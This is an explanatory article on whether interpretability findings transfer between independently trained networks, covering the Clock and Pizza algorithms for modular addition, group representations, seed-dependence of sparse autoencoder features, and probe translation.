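Interpretability researchers usually take one trained network apart and hope that what they find also applies to others. How much work they have to repeat after a new training run depends on what they found. A finding may concern a particular unit or weight, a feature (a direction in activation space that tracks something in the input), or an algorithm (the steps that lead from input to output). The small network from the first section and its swapped version compute the same function, but of these three findings about the original, only the algorithm also holds for the swapped version:

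| Finding | Original network | Swapped version | What to identify again in a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Hidden unit 2 responds to b | Hidden unit 1 responds to b | The unit's counterpart, if it has one |
| Feature | The direction (0, 1) tracks b | The direction (1, 0) tracks b | The direction, in the new network's coordinates |
| Algorithm | Add twice the positive part of a, subtract three times the positive part of b | The same | Whether the network uses the algorithm, and which units carry out each step |

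The search for a unit's counterpart in an independently trained network can also fail, because few individual units recur across language models trained from different seeds. A feature with no matching unit may still exist in the other network as a combination of several units. Two networks may also use the same algorithm on different features.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

Researchers have mostly used modular addition to test whether independently trained networks learn the same algorithm. In this task, a network has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. Hours on a clock work this way with n = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The task is small enough to check every possible input, and its mathematics is well understood.

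Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on this task with n = 59. Some had ordinary attention, while others had constant attention, so each token drew equally on both inputs whatever they were. Both designs often placed the numbers on circles, with the number t at the angle wt, where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With n = 12 and k = 1, this is a clock face with 30 degrees between neighbouring numbers.

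The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had described earlier in 2023, adds the two angles. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90, which makes 390 degrees, or 30 after a full turn, and 30 degrees is the position of 1. To do this with coordinates, the network has to multiply numbers from one input by numbers from the other, because

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

Ordinary attention can perform such multiplications, but constant attention cannot.

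The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead. On a circle with radius 1, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is also at 15 degrees, but 0.97 from the centre, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, at 195 degrees. All three pairs have the answer 1, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite pizza slices. The network needs only absolute values to find the right slices, and ReLU units can compute these because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

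The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With n = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues' networks compensated by using several circles with different frequencies, which put different pairs nearly opposite each other.

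For one circle, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock score for the correct answer is always 1. The Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are, and equals the distance of the midpoint from the centre: 0.26 for 10 and 3, and 0.97 for 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues used this difference, and a second one in how the output responds to small changes in each input, to tell the algorithms apart:

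| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity (near 100% if the output responds in the same way to both inputs, as in Pizza) | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance (low if the correct answer's score depends on a − b, as in Pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

For the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from each of its three main circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that mixed constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

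Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) still describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Both can be true if the other studies used training settings that tend to produce circles.

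### Different seeds, different circuits

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked at a larger family of tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, networks solve such tasks by assigning a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The network multiplies the matrices of its two inputs and compares the result with the matrix of every possible answer. Mathematicians call this assignment a representation, and each group has a fixed list of basic ones. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and each frequency gives a different representation, so the Clock algorithm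 is a special case of this method.

Chughtai and colleagues found evidence of this algorithm for seven groups and two architectures, with four seeds each, but the representations differed between seeds. In 50 runs on the rearrangement task, most networks relied on two representations, but some used more. Of the six candidate representations, two were common, three were less common, and one never appeared. They conclude that networks share general principles (weak universality) but not specific features and circuits (strong universality). Studying one network therefore does not show which circuits another will contain.

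Even the general principle is uncertain. Dashiell Stander and others (2024) trained networks on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the elements into subsets called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) reports that both explanations missed much of the networks' internal structure. It offers a more complete explanation, supported by mathematical proofs of how well the networks perform. The proofs worked for a large fraction of the networks, but many of the others did not fit the new explanation either.

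### A more abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the reported algorithms are versions of a single one. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks one remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, to find the remainder of 10 + 3 after division by 12, one can divide 13 by 3 and by 4 instead. Both divisions leave a remainder of 1, and the only number from 0 to 11 that also leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases is 1, so that is the answer.

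A prime number such as 59 cannot be broken up this way, but an approximate version still works. Each frequency arranges the 59 numbers around a circle in a different order. A hidden unit is active only if the answer lies in a certain stretch of its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. One frequency narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours, and several frequencies together single it out. In a simplified model, the score for answer c is

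$$\sum_{f}\cos\frac{2\pi f(a+b-c)}{n}.$$

With one frequency and n = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answers score 0.994. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which give the correct answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answers 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of n, and they found the same growth in trained networks.

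The study tested networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the first layer's hidden units with simple waves of the kind the theory predicts did not make the networks less accurate. Later layers of transformers needed an additional type of wave. The study covers only modular addition, and the extension to all groups is a conjecture.

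Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that Clock and Pizza networks are alike even at a more detailed level. They analysed all the hidden units with the same frequency together. In Zhong and colleagues' published Clock and Pizza networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these units' total inputs, and the inputs formed the same disc of midpoints in both. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

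One design, which received its two inputs side by side without adding them first, produced a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. The disc is a flattened version of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as members of one family. Someone who considers flattening an important difference could put them in separate families.

Whether the networks agree therefore depends on how much detail the description includes:

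| Description | Same in different networks? |
|---|---|
| The value of each weight | No |
| The frequencies or representations | Often not |
| How the two inputs are combined on one circle | Disputed |
| Several rough groupings that together single out the answer | Yes, in the designs McCracken and colleagues tested |
| The output is the remainder of a + b | Yes, in every network that solves the task |

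Agreement between networks is easier to find as descriptions become vaguer, but the vaguest one does not explain how a network works. A useful description makes predictions that could turn out to be false. Zhong and colleagues, for example, removed all but one circle from each of two networks. The Pizza network then failed completely for certain differences between a and b, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The abstract algorithm does not predict which of these will happen. To predict what a damaged network will get wrong, a researcher needs the more detailed description, even if it applies to fewer networks.

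### Features from sparse autoencoders

In language models, researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of directions, using only a few of them at a time. For a list of activations h, it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

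and training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. The activation function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is the feature's strength. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M. The SAEs received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because an SAE's features have no fixed order, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features across the two SAEs, once by incoming weights and once by outgoing weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity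 of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Training more SAEs reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases, and a researcher who had trained only the other SAE would not have found it.

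This variation comes from the SAEs, not from differences between independently trained language models, because both SAEs analysed the same model with the same weights. An SAE is itself a neural network whose loss has many minima, and training from a different starting point can lead to a different one.

Two SAEs can find different features in the same activations and both be right. Suppose the activations lie on a plane, and one SAE has three features, pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can reconstruct any point on the plane exactly by adding positive amounts of at most two of its features. But the closest features of the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by Paulo and Belrose's criterion the SAEs share no features, even though they represent the same plane.

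Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, although it compared only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier studies used smaller SAEs and a different activation function. In their own tests, ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than SAEs using TopK, a newer function that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell as the number of features increased.

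Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and searched for a counterpart to each feature in the other 95 SAEs. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of them, but most features had one either in nearly all the SAEs or in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the two studies used different language models, SAE sizes and matching criteria.

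Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, mattered more than unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. They removed random sets of each, taking four times as many unstable features because those are active less than half as often. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much more. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

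The individual directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, as in the example of the plane, but the region of activation space they covered was largely the same. Some overlap is inevitable, because the region's effective dimension is around 60% of the whole space's. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE also did almost as well on another, which is stronger evidence that these features were not random.

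Other researchers have tried to make SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues cite methods that tie the features to examples in the data, put them in a fixed order of importance, or combine several SAEs. Their own method collects features from several SAEs, removes duplicates and uses the most stable ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. But stability does not guarantee that a feature is part of how the model works, because SAEs trained from different seeds could share the same error.

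### Several explanations of one network

Even a single network with known weights may not have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks that learned simple true-or-false functions. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and check which met the usual standards of interpretability research.

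In all cases, more than one explanation fit the network. Several different circuits within it could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the analysis started from an algorithm instead, several algorithms matched the network's internal responses to interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activation space.

Two small examples show how this can happen. If either of two wheel-detecting units is enough to produce the label "car", two equally small circuits can each produce the same behaviour. In the second example, a unit has an activation of 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The unit computes "and" if 1 means "true", but "or" if 1 means "false" throughout, because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

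Training more networks would not settle such cases, because each new network could have the same two explanations. More demanding tests might settle them, and Méloux and colleagues mention proposals to require several complementary kinds of evidence before accepting an explanation. Their results come from tiny networks, so they do not show how many explanations of a large language model would pass every test. But they show that reproducing a network's behaviour is not enough to establish how it works.

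### Reusing a finding in another model

A claim about how networks of a certain kind solve a task needs evidence from more than one training run. If a circuit appeared in half of all possible runs, the chance of seeing it in five runs out of five would be about 3%, so finding it in all five is good evidence that it appears in more than half. Finding it in twenty runs out of twenty makes any share below about 86% unlikely. A single run is compatible with almost any share. These figures apply to runs that differ only in their seeds, since a new architecture or data set could change the circuit.

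A claim about one particular model, such as a language model already in use, does not require retraining that model. But if the claim depends on features from an SAE, researchers should retrain the SAE with other seeds, because the features might be a product of one SAE's starting weights.

If developers retrain a model from new random weights, they have to locate its features again. After fine-tuning, the units keep their positions, but the features can still change, so developers need to check them.

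A probe that works on one network can give wrong results on another. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations, usually by multiplying them by a list of weights w and adding up the results. For the small network, w = (0, 1) measures the positive part of b. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are (6, 1), and the probe correctly gives 1. The swapped version has the activations (1, 6), so the same probe gives 6. Nothing signals an error, because the lists have the same length and 6 is a plausible value.

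One remedy is to fit a new probe, which requires examples with known labels. The other is to translate the old one. To do this, run both networks on the same inputs and find the matrix N that best predicts the old activations h from the new ones h′. Then

$$w\cdot h\approx w\cdot (Nh')=(N^{\top}w)\cdot h',$$

so Nᵀw is the translated probe. For the swapped network, N exchanges the two activations and the probe becomes (1, 0), which gives 1 again. Finding N needs no labels, and the two layers can have different sizes. But the translation works only if the new activations contain the information the probe needs, in a form that a matrix can extract. It may also fail on inputs unlike those used to find N. A few labelled examples are therefore still necessary as a check.

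### The case that transfer is cheap

Some researchers expect much of this work to become routine, because networks trained on similar tasks may keep developing the same features and circuits. Chris Olah and others reported in 2020 that the early layers of many image networks contain curve detectors built from similar circuits. Chughtai and colleagues suggest there may be a "periodic table" of universal features. Such a table already exists for the rearrangement task, so a researcher who receives a new network can check it for six known representations instead of working out its algorithm from scratch, even though the seed affects which of the six the network uses.

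The best evidence for this view comes from the same task, in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* by Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026). Their networks represent each of the 120 rearrangements with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The numbers at any one position in all 120 lists form a point in a 120-dimensional space. Before training began, the researchers used only the rules of the group to derive two equally good 16-dimensional subspaces that these points could occupy if the network was to solve the task.

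All 20 training runs favoured the same one of the two. At the end of training, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared length lay in the predicted kind of subspace, compared with about 13% at a random start. Eight runs ended with only 33 to 58% there but still solved the task. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings to the predicted subspace from the beginning, the median number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy on new examples fell from 64,050 to 150. Knowledge about the solution therefore carried over to new networks.

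The finding carried over between networks without any matching of units because each axis of this space stands for one rearrangement, and the task determines which one. Findings expressed in terms of a network's inputs, rather than its units, avoid the main obstacle to comparing weights.

The preference for one subspace depended on the starting embeddings. When the researchers placed 18% of the embeddings' initial squared length in the other subspace, all ten runs ended in that subspace instead. Chughtai and colleagues saw more variety on this task, so the result may also depend on how the networks are trained. The calculation requires a task with known algebraic rules. Jeong and colleagues report that tasks without algebraic structure have no such subspace to calculate, and that the predicted subspace is no better than a random one when the network first has to process its inputs through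 an ordinary encoder.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable features show that a tool can give repeatable results on one model, but all 96 SAEs analysed the same GPT-2. They also cite a 2025 study by Wang and others that found corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures. Features with counterparts are easier to transfer, but a researcher still has to search the new model to learn which ones they are.
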